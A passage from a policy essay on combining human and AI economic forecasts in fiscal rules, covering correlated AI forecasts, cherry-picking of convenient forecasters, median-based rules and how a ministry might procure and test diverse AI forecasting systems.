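Asking one model to play many experts does not create independent opinions. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tried this with the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which gets nearly 60 replies a round. GPT-4o played 2,368 different economists in each of 50 survey rounds from 2013 to 2025. For each economist, the model received the bank's latest press release and recent data, then forecast inflation, growth and unemployment.

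The model was about as accurate as the humans, including in the six rounds after its training data ended. But the 2,368 economists it simulated hardly disagreed. In a typical round, forecasts of next year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points among the humans and 0.04 among the simulated economists, at least half of whom typically gave the same figure. Leaving out the descriptions of the economists made no measurable difference to accuracy. A minister who heard that 2,368 simulated experts agreed within a tenth of a point might think the forecast nearly certain, even though one model produced all the forecasts.

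Human and AI forecasters can also make the same mistakes. Alexander reports that the best of both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. One surprise at 5 per cent proves little, and some experts Alexander consulted do not think there is a general problem. But errors in the same direction year after year are hard to explain as luck, and adding a human panel to an AI one would not have corrected them. A finance ministry that forecasts how much AI will add to productivity should look for a forecaster who uses a different method.

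So far there is little sign that AI has made human forecasters more alike. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than they would have if people were simply learning the truth. The study could have missed a small effect, and Metaculus users are probably less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

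### Choosing the convenient forecast

A minister can use several forecasts to find the truth or to find an excuse. In the European survey, forecasts of long-run growth typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the seven outsiders who forecast British growth for 2029 differed by that much and made their forecasts independently, the highest would on average be about 0.4 points above the middle one. By the OBR's estimate, growth that much faster from 2027-28 would improve the current budget by about £20 billion in 2029-30, more than the headroom in the October 2026 Budget. A chancellor free to choose among the seven could therefore meet the fiscal rule without changing any policy.

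A minister can pick a favourable measure just as they can pick a favourable forecaster. Elmendorf warned MPs that with many indicators, "you can always point to the one you like". Coarser measures don't solve the problem. The Dutch once replaced decimals with arrows pointing up or down when costing party manifestos, but Van Geest said the parties realised that a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough for an upward arrow.

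A law that sets a numerical limit needs one number, so it should say in advance how to derive that number from several forecasts. The median is a good default because one extreme forecast hardly affects it. Suppose seven growth forecasts are 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9 per cent. The median and the rounded average are both 1.4. If the lowest forecaster switches to 3.0 to please the government, the average rises to 1.7 but the median only to 1.5. Chile's rule of dropping the highest and lowest estimates also limits the effect of extreme forecasts.

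Taking the median does not protect against someone who picks the forecasters. The organisers of Team B chose its panel on Soviet objectives from one side of the debate, and a ministry could do the same with economists or AI systems. The rule should therefore also specify who is on the list and who can change it. A parliamentary committee could approve changes that take effect only after the next budget, since nobody yet knows which forecast will be convenient then.

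Another way to handle disagreement between forecasts is to give only one of them legal force and require the government to explain any large gap between it and the others. Courts and markets still have a clear test, but the official issuer keeps most of its power because nobody can switch to a rival. Legislators can at least use the explanation to see which assumption to question.

Rival forecasters also need money that the government can't quietly withdraw. Van Geest told a committee of MPs that cutting a fiscal institution's resources is a bigger risk than dismissing its head, because a dismissal is very visible. The OBR's budget comes out of the Treasury's allocation, and Van Geest's review of the OBR recommended requiring the Chancellor to notify the committee before any major cut.

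### Buying AI forecasts for a public body

AI forecasts are cheap enough for a ministry to buy several, but it is hard to make sure they are different, because three vendors may sell forecasts from the same language model under three names.

The contract should require each vendor to name its base model, search provider and main data sources, and to give notice of changes. The ministry should count systems that share a base model, or vendors that share an owner, as one forecaster. At least one system should work without market prices or crowd forecasts, so that a single trader can't shift every forecast. The ministry should accept a slightly less accurate system if its errors differ enough from those of the others.

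The ministry can test for that difference before buying. In a practice exercise, staff add the same false news report to the documents that each system reads. If every system's forecast moves by ten points, the systems share a weakness, regardless of their contract terms. Staff should also score the systems on the same settled questions, using only events after every model's training ended, and check how often they miss in the same direction. Because forecasts also do so by chance, the ministry should compare that figure with how often the systems miss in the same direction as its own human forecasters.

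The officials responsible should write down their own probability, with a sentence of reasons, before they see any AI forecast, because their opinion won't be independent afterwards. Some will ask a chatbot first, so the ministry should check whether staff forecasts drift towards the AI ones over the months. If the forecasts do drift, it could ask a few outsiders without access to its systems to make the human forecast.

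The briefing should show every forecast. Suppose a ministry releases training money if there is a 50 per cent chance that unemployment will pass 5.5 per cent. Its staff estimate 35 per cent, and four AI systems give 40, 42, 45 and 70 per cent. The rule, fixed in advance, is to use the median, which is 42, so the ministry does not release the money. It still has to find out why one system gave 70 and record the reason beside the decision. If that system had found a report of a factory closure that the others missed, the staff could give the report to every system and run all the forecasts again. The ministry should publish both rounds, including the staff's original 35, so that nobody can repeat the forecasts and keep only the result they prefer.
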